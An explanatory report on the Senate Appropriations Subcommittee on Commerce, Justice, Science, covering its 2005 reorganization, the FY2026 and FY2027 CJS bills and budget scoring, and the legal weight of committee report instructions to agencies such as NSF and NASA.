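# The Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies and its role in federal science funding

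## What does the subcommittee fund, and how did these agencies come under it?

The Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies is one of twelve subcommittees of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the Senate's versions of the annual laws that fund the federal government. Each year the subcommittee drafts the CJS bill, which funds the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and several smaller agencies. For fiscal year 2026 (FY2026, October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026), the bill came to $82.6 billion. Nobody designed this grouping as a whole. Commerce and Justice have shared a subcommittee for most of the past century. NASA and NSF joined them only in 2005, after a fight in which one House leader's interest in the space program mattered a good deal.

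### Appropriations, authorizations and the twelve bills

The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation "made by Law". An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit federal money for a stated purpose and period. An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and may suggest a funding level, but normally provides no money. The authorization is supposed to come first, but many programs receive appropriations without one, according to *House and Senate VA/HUD Appropriations Subcommittees*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics.

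The law that authorized NSF set a target of 15 percent growth a year, but in 2005 the White House asked Congress for an increase of 2.4 percent. The target was an authorization, so it gave NSF no money to spend. AIP's *Tough Appropriations Hearing for OSTP and NSF Budget Request* (2005) reports that John Culberson, a Texas Republican on the House subcommittee, complained that increases should be much closer to the target.

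Most of the money in the CJS bill is discretionary spending, which Congress sets every year, unlike benefits such as Social Security that permanent law funds automatically.

The Constitution lets Congress organize its appropriations work as it likes. The First Congress funded the whole government with a single bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Subcommittee Structure* (2023), Congress split that bill in 1794 and kept splitting it as the government grew, and in the late nineteenth century the Appropriations Committees began giving each bill to a small group of members. This division of labor lets a dozen or so senators hold hearings on a few agencies and get to know their budgets. Today each chamber has twelve subcommittees, each responsible for one bill. The committees draw the boundaries themselves, so a few dozen members can move an agency from one bill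 to another without passing a law.

### What the bill pays for

President Trump signed the FY2026 CJS bill on January 23, 2026, in a package with two other spending bills. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

| Part of the bill | FY2026 | Main pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $37.1 billion | FBI, $10.6 billion; federal prisons, $8.4 billion; Marshals Service, $4.0 billion |
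| Science agencies | $33.2 billion | NASA, $24.4 billion; NSF, $8.75 billion; Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), $8 million |
| Commerce Department | $11.1 billion | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), $6.2 billion; National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $1.8 billion; Census Bureau, $1.5 billion; Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), $235 million; National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), $51 million |
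| Related agencies | $1.2 billion | Legal Services Corporation, $540 million; Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, $435 million |

NOAA forecasts the weather and manages fisheries. NIST develops measurement science and technical standards and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office. NTIA advises the President on communications and information policy. BIS runs export controls, which limit the sensitive technologies companies may sell abroad. NSF pays for basic research and education in the nonmedical sciences and engineering, much of it at universities. OSTP, a small White House office, advises the President on science and technology and coordinates policy across agencies.

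The Patent and Trademark Office spends almost $5 billion a year, but user fees cover all of it, so it adds nothing to the total. The figures also leave out money that agencies sometimes get from other laws. NTIA's figure is $51 million, but in FY2022 it received about $46 billion, nearly all of it from the infrastructure law of 2021.

The subcommittee's "science agencies" do not include every federal agency that funds research. Congress funds the National Institutes of Health through the Labor and Health bill and the Energy Department's research through the Energy and Water bill.

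### How the subcommittee formed

Until the early 1920s, Congress sorted its spending bills largely by topic, and one department's money could be split among several bills. Bills from the Military Affairs Committee funded the War Department's military activities, a rivers and harbors bill funded its Corps of Engineers, and another bill, which covered most of the government, funded the salaries of its civilian administrators. When the new Bureau of the Budget put together the first presidential budget, it recommended one bill per department or group of departments, with salaries and programs together. The House agreed, and because it acts first on spending bills by custom, the Senate then received bills that did not match its committees. In 1922 the Senate reorganized along the same departmental lines.

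The House's new list had one subcommittee for the State and Justice Departments and the courts, and another for Commerce and Labor. Congress combined their bills in 1924 and later split Labor off. By 1947 both chambers had a subcommittee for State, Justice, Commerce and the Judiciary. That grouping lasted until 2005, apart from some changes in the 1950s and early 1960s. NIST and NOAA came under the subcommittee because they belong to the Commerce Department.

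NASA and NSF were instead funded through the "independent offices" bill, which covered agencies outside any department. Housing and Urban Development became a department in 1965 and Veterans Affairs in 1988, and the bill took on their names. By FY2005, the last year of the old arrangement, the "VA-HUD" bill covered veterans, housing, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and NSF (Congressional Research Service, *Appropriations for FY2005*).

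### The fight of 2005

The push to break up VA-HUD came from Tom DeLay of Texas, the House majority leader, who in late 2004 floated a plan to cut the number of subcommittees from thirteen to ten. Some scientists liked the idea. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing researchers in Washington, argued in *Could An Appropriations Reorganization Help U.S. Science?* (2004) that the old boundaries made unrelated agencies compete for the same money, and that science usually lost. NSF and NASA competed with veterans and housing programs, while NIST and NOAA competed with the State Department. CRA hoped for a subcommittee covering all the main civilian research agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, with its own spending limit that would make Congress's support for science easy to see.

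Scott Lilly, a former staff director of the House Appropriations Committee, gave a less flattering account of the plan in Roll Call's *Does Rearranging Appropriations Panels Make Any Sense?* (2005). DeLay, whose district bordered NASA's Johnson Space Center, wanted money for the President's initiative to send astronauts to the Moon and Mars. But the same bill funded veterans' health care, which both parties protected, and its fast-rising cost left less for everything else. In 2004 DeLay saved the Moon-Mars money by threatening to keep the bill off the House floor. Lilly thought DeLay wanted to avoid competing with veterans' health care for money every year.

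Jerry Lewis, the new House Appropriations chairman, gave other reasons when he announced a version of the plan on February 9, 2005. In the text SpaceNews carried, he promised less time on the floor, more time for oversight, and bills done on time and under budget. His committee adopted the plan 36 to 24. David Obey, the committee's senior Democrat, said the idea came from DeLay's office, but Lewis insisted the plan was his own. Roll Call's *Senate Shelves Approps Changes, for Now* (2005) reported both claims, along with a jibe from the Democratic whip, Steny Hoyer, that he had heard no great outcry during the election about having thirteen subcommittees.

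Obey was probably right about where the plan came from, because supporters of the change said much the same. CRA's *DeLay Gets His Appropriations Reorganization* (2005) listed separating NASA's funding from that of veterans and housing programs among DeLay's primary goals, but still described the result as a net gain for NASA and NSF. Its lesser concern was that NSF would still have to compete with NASA, DeLay's favorite, and now also with NOAA, whose budget held many earmarks (money that members set aside for named projects).

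Lilly had two practical objections to the move. Unless the Senate copied the House exactly, the two chambers would have to reconcile mismatched bills. He also doubted that the move would help the Moon-Mars plan. When 35 Georgetown graduate students in five groups were told to cut federal spending, the plan was the only cut that every group accepted. Lilly argued that such an unpopular program would lose its money to more popular programs in any bill.

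The loudest opponent in the Senate was Kit Bond of Missouri, who stood to lose the VA-HUD subcommittee he chaired. He was also one of NSF's strongest supporters and had been trying to double its budget. At a February 17 hearing, transcribed at the start of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2006), he called the House's action "hasty and ill-advised". He predicted that it would force Congress to pass an omnibus, a single huge bill at the end of the year, and said basic research had lost money in the last one.

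The Senate followed in part. On March 2 the Appropriations Committee's Republicans voted unanimously to abolish VA-HUD and keep twelve subcommittees. NASA, NSF and OSTP moved to the old Commerce-Justice-State subcommittee. The State Department moved from there to the foreign operations subcommittee, and the federal courts moved to the one that handled transportation and the Treasury. Roll Call's *Senate Finalizes Panel Overhaul* (2005) describes how the chairmen then changed seats. Bond took transportation, displacing Richard Shelby of Alabama, who took Commerce, Justice and Science from an unhappy Judd Gregg of New Hampshire. This benefited the space program, because Shelby and Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, both had major NASA facilities in their home states. Government Executive's *Senate appropriations reorganization could come this week* (2005) had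 already identified them as natural allies on NASA's budget.

The House, meanwhile, had kept the State Department with Commerce and Justice. The University of Colorado's *Senate Reorganizes* (2005) counted $8.5 billion a year that the two chambers now assigned to non-matching subcommittees, and expected some trouble but no breakdown. Although the Senate subcommittee no longer handled State, its first bill came from the House as a bill for "Science, the Departments of State, Justice, and Commerce".

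Congress passed its FY2006 bills separately that year, without the omnibus Bond had expected. The House Appropriations Committee, assessing its own work, later credited the reorganization with better oversight and timelier bills. But for FY2007, a stopgap law that ran to the end of September replaced most of the bills, including CJS. In 2007 the House moved the State Department to its foreign operations subcommittee, and both chambers adopted the CJS subcommittee's present name and boundaries. The Congressional Research Service found only one notable difference in jurisdiction left between the chambers in 2023, over the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

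### Science beside the FBI and the prisons

Each subcommittee works under a yearly ceiling, its 302(b) allocation, so more money for one agency in the bill leaves less for the others. Before 2005, NSF competed with veterans' hospitals for funding. At his February hearing, Bond cited shortfalls in veterans' medical care, community development grants and clean water as reasons money for NSF would be hard to find. NSF now competes with law enforcement and prisons. The FBI and the federal prison system together account for $19 billion, more than twice NSF's budget, and the prisons have to house everyone the courts send them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists law enforcement, scientific research and space exploration among its "competing priorities".

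AIP reported in March 2005 that most observers expected science to gain from the swap. The last ten years suggest that Justice is a strong but not overwhelming competitor for funding. From FY2017 to FY2026, funding grew by 29 percent for the Justice Department and 22 percent for the science agencies, including supplemental money and without adjusting for inflation. Funding for both has fallen since its peak in FY2023, by about 6 percent for science and about 4 percent for Justice. These figures can't show whether science gained from the swap, because nobody knows how NASA and NSF would have fared if they had competed with rising veterans' costs for two more decades.

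The President's FY2027 request shows the trade-off most clearly, seeking $2.1 billion more for prisons and $4.8 billion less for NSF. Senate appropriators instead proposed modest increases for NSF and for NASA's science programs (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

CRA hoped to gauge support for science from the CJS spending ceiling alone, but could not, because a higher ceiling may pay for more prison guards rather than more research.

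### Members, leaders and staff

All of the subcommittee's members sit on the full Appropriations Committee, and the majority party holds most of the seats. The first roster, in 2005, had eight Republicans and seven Democrats. The full committee's two leaders also sit ex officio (by virtue of their office) on every subcommittee they have not joined as regular members, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Chairwoman Mikulski Announces New Subcommittee Assignments* (2013).

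The chair, who comes from the majority party, calls the hearings, decides what goes into the draft bill that members then amend, and leads the Senate's side in negotiations with the House. People in Washington call the appropriations chairs "cardinals". The ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, has no scheduling power but usually influences the draft, because a spending bill normally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster and few majorities are that large.

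Much of the work falls to a small staff, who read the agencies' budget requests, sort through requests from other senators, and draft the funding amounts and the written instructions that go with them. In 2005 the subcommittee had eight professional staff, five for the majority and three for the minority, to cover programs ranging from fisheries to the space station.

Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chairs the subcommittee. Its ranking member is Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, where NIST's headquarters and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center are located. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will hold 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). A Democrat will then chair the subcommittee, and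 Van Hollen is the natural candidate. He lost a closed-door vote for majority leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1, as News From The States' *Schumer defeats Van Hollen in closed-door vote for US Senate majority leader* (2026) reported.

The Republican side is less settled. Susan Collins of Maine, who chairs the full committee, lost her seat, and Rowe (2026) reported in *Murkowski vying for ranking member on Senate Appropriations Committee* that Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wants to succeed her as the committee's top Republican. Seniority would normally give Murkowski the post, but Moran is challenging her. Some Republicans worry that Murkowski would make spending deals with Democrats that the rest of the party would not support, according to a Politico story that Boggioni summarized in *Thune's leadership rattled as GOP brawl threatens to blow up Senate seniority*.

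In January Democrats will gain control of the hearings, the first draft and most of the staff positions. They will still be four votes short of 60, and any bill they pass will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Their first full bill will be for FY2028, though they may also inherit the FY2027 bill if Congress does not finish it this month.

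## How does a spending ceiling become a bill, and a bill become law?

The yearly cycle is supposed to take about eight months. The President sends Congress a budget in early February, the two chambers write and reconcile their bills over the spring and summer, and the CJS bill becomes law before the fiscal year starts on October 1. But the FY2026 bill became law almost four months late. The FY2027 bill is more than two months late, and no Senate committee has voted on it.

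### The request, the hearings and the senators' letters

The President's budget has no legal force, and Congress has lately refused the deepest cuts in it. For FY2026 the administration asked for $67.4 billion for the CJS agencies and Congress gave them $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The budget justifications are more useful to appropriators, because in them each agency explains, program by program, what it wants and what the money would buy. In the report on its FY2026 bill, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee called these documents its "primary tool" for evaluating requests and told agencies to deliver them at the same time as the President's budget.

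In the spring the subcommittee's chair calls agency heads to hearings, where members question them about the budget request but don't vote. The answers help members decide which proposals to resist.

Meanwhile, other senators send in requests. Some ask for more money for a national program or a sentence of instructions to an agency. Others ask for congressionally directed spending on a named project in the senator's state. The chair and ranking member decide which requests go into the draft. The list of chosen projects takes up about twenty pages of the FY2026 report.

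### Who sets the ceiling

The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 lays out how the subcommittee is supposed to get its ceiling. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, a spending plan that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and does not go to the President. The resolution sets the total that the Appropriations Committee may spend in the coming year, called the 302(a) allocation after a section of the Act. The committee then divides this total among its twelve subcommittees, and each share is called a 302(b) allocation.

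The chair of the full committee proposes the division and the committee votes on it. Moran and Van Hollen can lobby for a bigger share, but they don't set it. At this stage, the CJS agencies compete with the military, medical research and veterans' care. Going by the base spending in the Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Status of Discretionary Appropriation Legislation* (2026), the CJS bill received about 5 percent of the money in the eleven FY2026 bills that had become law by early February, and the defense bill received 53 percent. The Homeland Security bill was still unfinished.

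On the Senate floor, senators enforce the ceiling through a point of order, a formal objection that a bill or amendment breaks the rules. Any senator can raise one against a measure that would push the subcommittee over its 302(b) allocation. The objection blocks the measure unless 60 senators vote to waive it. If nobody objects, the Senate can go over the ceiling without a separate vote.

Emergency money doesn't count against the ceiling. The FY2024 CJS act labeled $2 billion of its funding an emergency requirement, and Congress repeated the label for FY2025. But the law released the money only if the President agreed that it was for an emergency, and the White House agreed to just $1.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Appropriators who use the label to get around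 their ceiling therefore let the President refuse the money even after the bill becomes law.

When Congress fails to adopt a budget resolution in time, as it often does, it can pass a law or a separate resolution that "deems" a figure to be the 302(a) allocation. It can also write spending caps into law, as it did for FY2024 and FY2025 in the 2023 debt-limit deal.

The Senate committee wrote its FY2026 CJS bill without a formal spending ceiling. The Congressional Budget Office noted that as late as February 3, 2026, nobody had set a 302 allocation for the committee or any of its subcommittees. In July 2025 the committee had described the bill as "consistent with the allocation", but that allocation must have been a working figure that the appropriators had settled among themselves. A senator could not have used it for a 302(b) point of order, because it had no legal force. The restraint that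 year was political, since the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the President's signature.

### How $82.6 billion fits under $78.0 billion

The FY2026 bill has two totals. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $82.6 billion, which is the new money that agencies received. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* gives a "total discretionary allocation" of $78.0 billion, which is the bill's cost after the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's scorekeeper, subtracted certain savings.

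| Step | Billions |
|---|---|
| New appropriations | $82.619 |
| Rescissions of old money | −$0.709 |
| Changes in mandatory programs, chiefly the Crime Victims Fund | −$3.396 |
| Other differences | −$0.503 |
| CBO's score | $78.011 |

A rescission cancels money that Congress provided in an earlier year and an agency has not yet committed. CBO counts the canceled amount as a saving, which makes room for new spending.

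Fines and penalties from federal criminal cases go into the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for victims' compensation and services. Without a limit in the CJS bill, the fund's whole balance would be available to spend. The FY2026 bill capped the year's spending at $1.95 billion, and the money this held back counted as a saving.

CBO does not name the fund in its $3.4 billion line, but its estimates show $2.7 billion of the saving reversing in FY2027, as one would expect from a cap that only delays spending. Congress can then impose a new cap and claim much of the same saving again. Holding back victims' money this way let the subcommittee fit up to $3.4 billion more for other programs under the same ceiling. Neither CBO nor the Congressional Research Service itemizes the last half billion dollars of the difference.

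### More for one agency, less for another

The FY2026 law shows the trade-off between agencies clearly because its total hardly changed. According to the Congressional Research Service, new appropriations rose by $185 million from FY2025, or 0.2 percent. Funding rose by $744 million for Commerce and $178 million for Justice, but fell by $712 million for the science agencies and $26 million for the related agencies. NASA's funding fell by $400 million and NSF's by $310 million. Most of Commerce's increase went to NIST, which also does science, so the year was not simply a loss for research.

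A senator who wanted to restore NSF's $310 million would have had to propose either cutting other programs in the bill to pay for it or raising the ceiling for the whole bill. Under a fixed 302(a) total, raising that ceiling means lowering another subcommittee's, and that subcommittee's chair would probably object.

### Drafting and markup

The chair's staff write the draft and negotiate it with the ranking member's staff. In the House, the subcommittee then holds a markup, a meeting where members can amend the bill and vote on it, before the full committee holds another.

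The Senate subcommittee currently skips its own markup and sends its bill straight to the full committee. For FY2026, only the full committee held a markup. For FY2027, fedbudgetguy's tracker, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, lists a subcommittee vote and a full committee vote for the House, but has a line only for the full committee for the Senate. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) likewise describes the full committee's meeting as the next step for the Senate draft. No rule requires this, and the subcommittee held brief markups as late as 2019.

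The chair and ranking member settle nearly all of the amounts in private, before any senator votes. An amendment in full committee needs a majority of its 29 members, and one that adds money also needs an offsetting cut.

### The FY2026 bill

The full committee took up the FY2026 bill on July 10, 2025, but a dispute over the FBI's headquarters undid a 21 to 6 vote in favor. The administration wanted to move the FBI into the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington, although the government had earlier chosen Greenbelt, Maryland. Van Hollen, whose state stood to lose the headquarters, won an amendment to block the move. Republicans who had supported the bill then withdrew their support, and the committee broke off without approving anything. It met again on July 17, dropped the amendment and approved the bill 19 to 10.

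The fight had nothing to do with science, but it held up the budgets of NASA and NSF for a week. A political dispute over any agency in the CJS bill can hold up funding for the others.

The House committee approved its own version on September 10. Neither bill became law. The fiscal year began without an appropriations law for these agencies, the government shut down for 43 days, and a stopgap law called a continuing resolution (CR) then kept the agencies open until January 30.

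The committee and subcommittee leaders of both parties now usually merge the House and Senate spending bills in private and put the result into a new bill, instead of using the conference committee that textbooks describe, in which members from both chambers meet. In this case they combined the CJS bill with the Energy and Water and Interior bills. The House Rules Committee posted the text on January 5, 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 6938, Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026).

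The House passed the package on January 8 by 397 to 28, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 6938*. On January 15 the Senate voted 85 to 14 to end debate, which required 60 votes, and then passed the package 82 to 15, according to LegiScan's *US HB6938*. President Trump signed it on January 23 as Public Law 119-74. Most members of Congress had the final text for only a few days before they voted.

The final amounts were closer to the Senate's bill than to the House's. Before rescissions and scoring, the Senate committee had proposed $83.0 billion and the House committee $80.2 billion, and the law provided $82.6 billion. The science agencies got $33.2 billion, about two-thirds of the way from the House figure of $31.8 billion to the Senate's $33.9 billion. Negotiators can also go outside the range, as they did for Commerce, which received $11.1 billion, more than either committee had proposed.

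### The FY2027 bill

For FY2027 the President asked for $75.2 billion, with 13 percent more for the Justice Department and 31 percent less for the science agencies. The House subcommittee approved its bill on April 30. The full House committee approved the bill on May 13 in a 32 to 28 party-line vote, reported in Bloomberg Government's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). Democrats objected to provisions in the Commerce and Justice parts of the bill and to the amount for NASA's science programs. As of mid-November the full House had not voted on the bill.

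The Senate committee posted its draft on November 12, nine days after the election, and had not scheduled a markup. The bill text is labeled a draft "in preparation for markup" and has a June 2026 reporting date with the day left blank, so the committee had probably hoped to act in the summer. Since no senator has voted on the draft, it is best read as an opening position for talks with the House.

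| | Bill total | NASA | NASA science programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 law | $82.6 billion before savings, $78.0 billion after | $24.4 billion | $7.3 billion |
| President's request | $75.2 billion before savings | $18.8 billion | $3.9 billion |
| House committee's bill | $77.3 billion after savings | $24.4 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Senate draft | $81.1 billion, probably after savings | $24.9 billion | $7.4 billion |

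The totals in the table are not all on the same basis. The request is the total of new money before rescissions and the scoring of the Crime Victims Fund. The House figure is the total after both, since the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* puts it $670 million below FY2026, which is correct only if the comparison is with the $78.0 billion total. The Senate figure is probably on the same basis as the House's, because the Senate Appropriations Committee describes its $81.1 billion as "regular discretionary budget authority", the term it used for the $79.7 billion in its FY2026 bill.

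On that reading, the Senate draft is about $3 billion above the FY2026 law and $3.7 billion above the House bill. The request is also further from the House bill than it looks, because the administration proposed $2.9 billion in rescissions, which alone would lower its total to $72.2 billion.

Both chambers rejected the President's proposed cut to NASA but would divide the money differently. The House committee kept NASA's total at its FY2026 level but cut science by about $1.3 billion, leaving more for the agency's other work. The Senate draft slightly raises both NASA's total and its science funding.

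The President asked for $4.0 billion for NSF, less than half of the $8.75 billion it received for FY2026. The Senate draft would provide $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Bloomberg Government found that most of the cuts in the House committee's bill fell on science, research and economic programs.

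### Running on a continuing resolution

The CJS agencies have had no full-year budget since October 1. On September 1 the House cleared a continuing resolution that keeps the government open through December 11 (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026).

A CR usually lets an agency keep spending at last year's rate and bars it from starting new programs. This is a problem for agencies whose needs are growing, such as the Census Bureau, which is preparing for the 2030 count. The Senate draft would raise the Bureau's budget from $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion. Under a CR it would stay at about $1.5 billion unless Congress added an exception, called an anomaly. For NSF, a CR is much better than the President's request, because last year's rate is more than twice what he asked for.

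Sometimes a CR lasts the whole year, as it did for FY2025. That law, which came without the usual explanatory statement, held most CJS accounts at their FY2024 level but removed the money that had gone to earmarks. As a result, NIST's main research account fell by 20.6 percent and the Justice Department's community policing account by 37.2 percent. These cuts matched the previous year's earmarks, so funding for the agencies' regular programs stayed roughly flat. Congress also made exceptions, such as adding $136 million for holding federal prisoners.

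Another continuing resolution (CR) is the most likely outcome this month. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November, "I'm not hearing anybody talking about actually getting the appropriation bills done". *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the White House had suggested an extension to March 31, while some Democrats wanted one that ended in February.

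By December 7 the two chambers still had no deal. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing a large year-end package that would fund the government into early 2027 and could also carry the defense policy bill and a farm bill. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. The hardest part of the talks was a compromise to stop funding offensive military action against Iran while giving the Pentagon money to replace its munitions. If the talks fail, NASA and NSF will have to stop most of their work after Friday night, while FBI agents and prison guards work without pay.

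## What force do the subcommittee's written instructions have?

When Congress funded NSF for FY2026, it told the agency not to cut any research directorate more than 5 percent below its FY2024 level. NSF planned deeper cuts to six directorates. This probably broke no law, because Congress put the limit in a document accompanying the act, not in the act itself. Most of the subcommittee's instructions to agencies are in documents like this. Agencies have usually followed the instructions anyway, because the same appropriators write the next year's bill.

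### From committee report to final agreement

Instructions can appear in four places. Only the bill text becomes law. The Senate and House committees each publish a report with their own bill, explaining the amounts and telling agencies how to use them. When the chambers agree on a final bill, the negotiators add a joint explanatory statement, which settles differences between the two reports.

The joint statement doesn't repeat everything in the committee reports. By convention, an instruction in one chamber's report still stands unless the joint statement contradicts it, even if the other chamber never discussed it. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association that lobbies for social science, applies this rule to both chambers' CJS reports. The *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Cole* (2026), published in the Congressional Record, states the convention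 for another FY2026 spending package. It says that the House report's language "carries the same weight" as the negotiators' own and that agencies should comply with it.

The House and Senate reports sometimes disagree. AIP reported that for FY2026 the Senate committee told agencies to give it 90 days' notice of layoffs, while the House committee asked for 30. An agency could satisfy both by giving 90 days' notice.

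The joint statement can also weaken an instruction in the Senate report. The Senate's FY2026 report called for NSF's social sciences directorate to receive at least its FY2024 funding, according to AERA's *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals*. The joint statement then set its 5 percent limit on cuts for every directorate. Since the joint statement takes precedence, NSF could reasonably conclude that it could cut the social sciences by 5 percent.

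### Only the act binds

The leading case is *Lincoln v. Vigil*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1993. The Indian Health Service had run a program for disabled children in the Southwest. Congress never named the program in an appropriations act, but its committees had mentioned it in their reports. When the Service ended the program to use its staff elsewhere, families sued.

The Court ruled that when Congress gives an agency a lump sum, judges can't review how the agency divides it among the purposes the law allows. The committee reports didn't change this, because Congress has to write a limit into a statute to restrict the agency's choices. The Court added that an agency that ignored Congress's expectations might face "grave political consequences", but it is up to Congress, not judges, to impose them.

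The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had taken the same position in 1975. Congress had given the Navy money for a new fighter, and the negotiators had instructed the Navy in their report to adapt the plane the Air Force had chosen. The Navy picked a different one, and LTV Aerospace, a losing contractor, protested. GAO found that the Navy had acted legally, because the instruction was not in the act.

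These rulings leave NSF a lot of freedom. Congress generally appropriates NSF's money by account, and three of the agency's six accounts hold over 90 percent of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The main research account funds the research directorates, including biology, engineering and the social sciences, from a single sum.

Congress can make part of an accompanying document binding by incorporating it into the act. The FY2024 CJS act did this for NIST's earmarks by appropriating money for the projects and amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement.

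According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 6938 Bill Summary*, a broader clause in the FY2026 package gives the explanatory statement the same effect on allocating funds as a conference committee's statement. A conference committee's statement doesn't bind agencies, so the clause doesn't make the explanatory statement binding. It mostly makes up for Congress no longer holding conferences on these bills.

### "Shall", "up to" and "encourages"

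When an act says an agency "shall" do something, the agency must do it. "Not less than" sets a minimum. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), the FY2026 act, requires that "not less than $16,400,000" go to enforcing duties on Chinese imports that are subsidized or sold at unfairly low prices. "Up to" and "not to exceed" set a maximum, so the agency may spend less, or nothing. The White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), the administration's draft FY2027 text for NSF, would keep some research money available indefinitely for polar work, in an amount "not to exceed $500,000,000."

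The same words are not legally binding in a committee report, so the Senate's "no less than" for the social sciences was a request.

Committees mostly use the verbs "directs" and "encourages" to give instructions in their reports. "Directs" introduces an order that the committee expects the agency to carry out, often by a deadline. "Encourages" expresses a preference, and an agency that declines risks little. In the January statement in the Congressional Record, negotiators directed the Treasury to produce a plan against online scams within 180 days. They only encouraged its financial crimes office to make sure banks were following existing rules against financing child exploitation.

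When an issue matters enough, appropriators put their instructions in the act itself. Universities negotiate rates with the government for indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for laboratories, utilities and administration. In 2025 NSF and other agencies tried to cap these rates, and courts rejected the caps, as AIP reported. The Senate committee responded by adding section 542 to its FY2026 bill, which the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) describes. The final law barred NSF, NASA and the Commerce Department from changing the negotiated rates that year, according to Insight Into Academia's *Congress Pushes Back on Trump's Science Cuts, Offering Stability for University Research*. Under the House's FY2027 bill, which the University of Washington quoted, the agencies "shall continue to apply" the negotiated rates.

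### Why agencies usually comply

An agency that ignores the committees' instructions has to ask them for money again a few months later. The committees can then cut its budget, turn the instruction into law, or repeat it. In the FY2026 joint statement, negotiators told OSTP to repeal a 2022 memo on free public access to federally funded research. OSTP had not done so when the House committee wrote its FY2027 report. The committee therefore directed NSF to pause its new access policies until OSTP acted, and to report back within 30 days of the bill becoming law. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) quotes the passage.

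Congress has also written some reporting duties into law. Recent CJS acts give agencies 45 days to send the committees a spending plan showing how they intend to divide each account. After that, an agency that wants to move money between programs within an account (reprogramming) must often notify the committees.

Section 505 of the FY2024 CJS act, a standing provision, requires 15 days' notice before an agency increases a program by an amount "in excess of $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less". It also requires notice of a 10 percent cut. For a $100 million program, an agency would have to report an increase of more than $500,000 or a cut of $10 million. An agency must also give notice before it creates or eliminates a program of any size.

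The law requires agencies to notify the committees but not to get their permission. Congress can't give its committees a binding veto over how agencies use their money, because the Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. By custom, though, agencies have often held off when the committees objected.

Audits and reporting requirements provide another check. The Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2027 draft would require agencies to report cost overruns above 10 percent immediately. Inspectors general would review grants and contracts, and GAO would report twice a year on large NASA projects and NSF construction. These checks work well for finding waste and overruns but are less useful when an agency openly disagrees with Congress about what to fund.

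### A year without instructions

Congress passed the full-year continuing resolution (CR) for FY2025 without an explanatory statement, although both committees had written bills and reports in 2024. The House committee had proposed $34.4 billion for the science agencies and the Senate committee $35.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The CR gave them $33.9 billion. Because no joint statement adopted either report, neither could be taken as the view of Congress as a whole.

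The CR carried over the conditions in the FY2024 act, including the rule on reprogramming. But agencies and committees normally measure changes against the program amounts in the latest explanatory statement, and FY2025 had none. The FY2024 figures could serve as a guide, but Congress had written them for a different year. This gave the agencies more room to decide how much their programs should receive.

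Congress could still give specific orders, but only by writing them into law. *119th Congress Public Law 4*, the text of the continuing resolution, changed individual amounts by "substituting" new figures for those in earlier acts. This works for a few dozen amounts, but not for the hundreds of instructions in a normal committee report.

### NSF and the 5 percent limit

NSF's FY2026 budget is a good test of compliance because the agency's main research account received $7,176.5 million, the same as in FY2024. The agency could not blame a smaller appropriation for cuts to its directorates.

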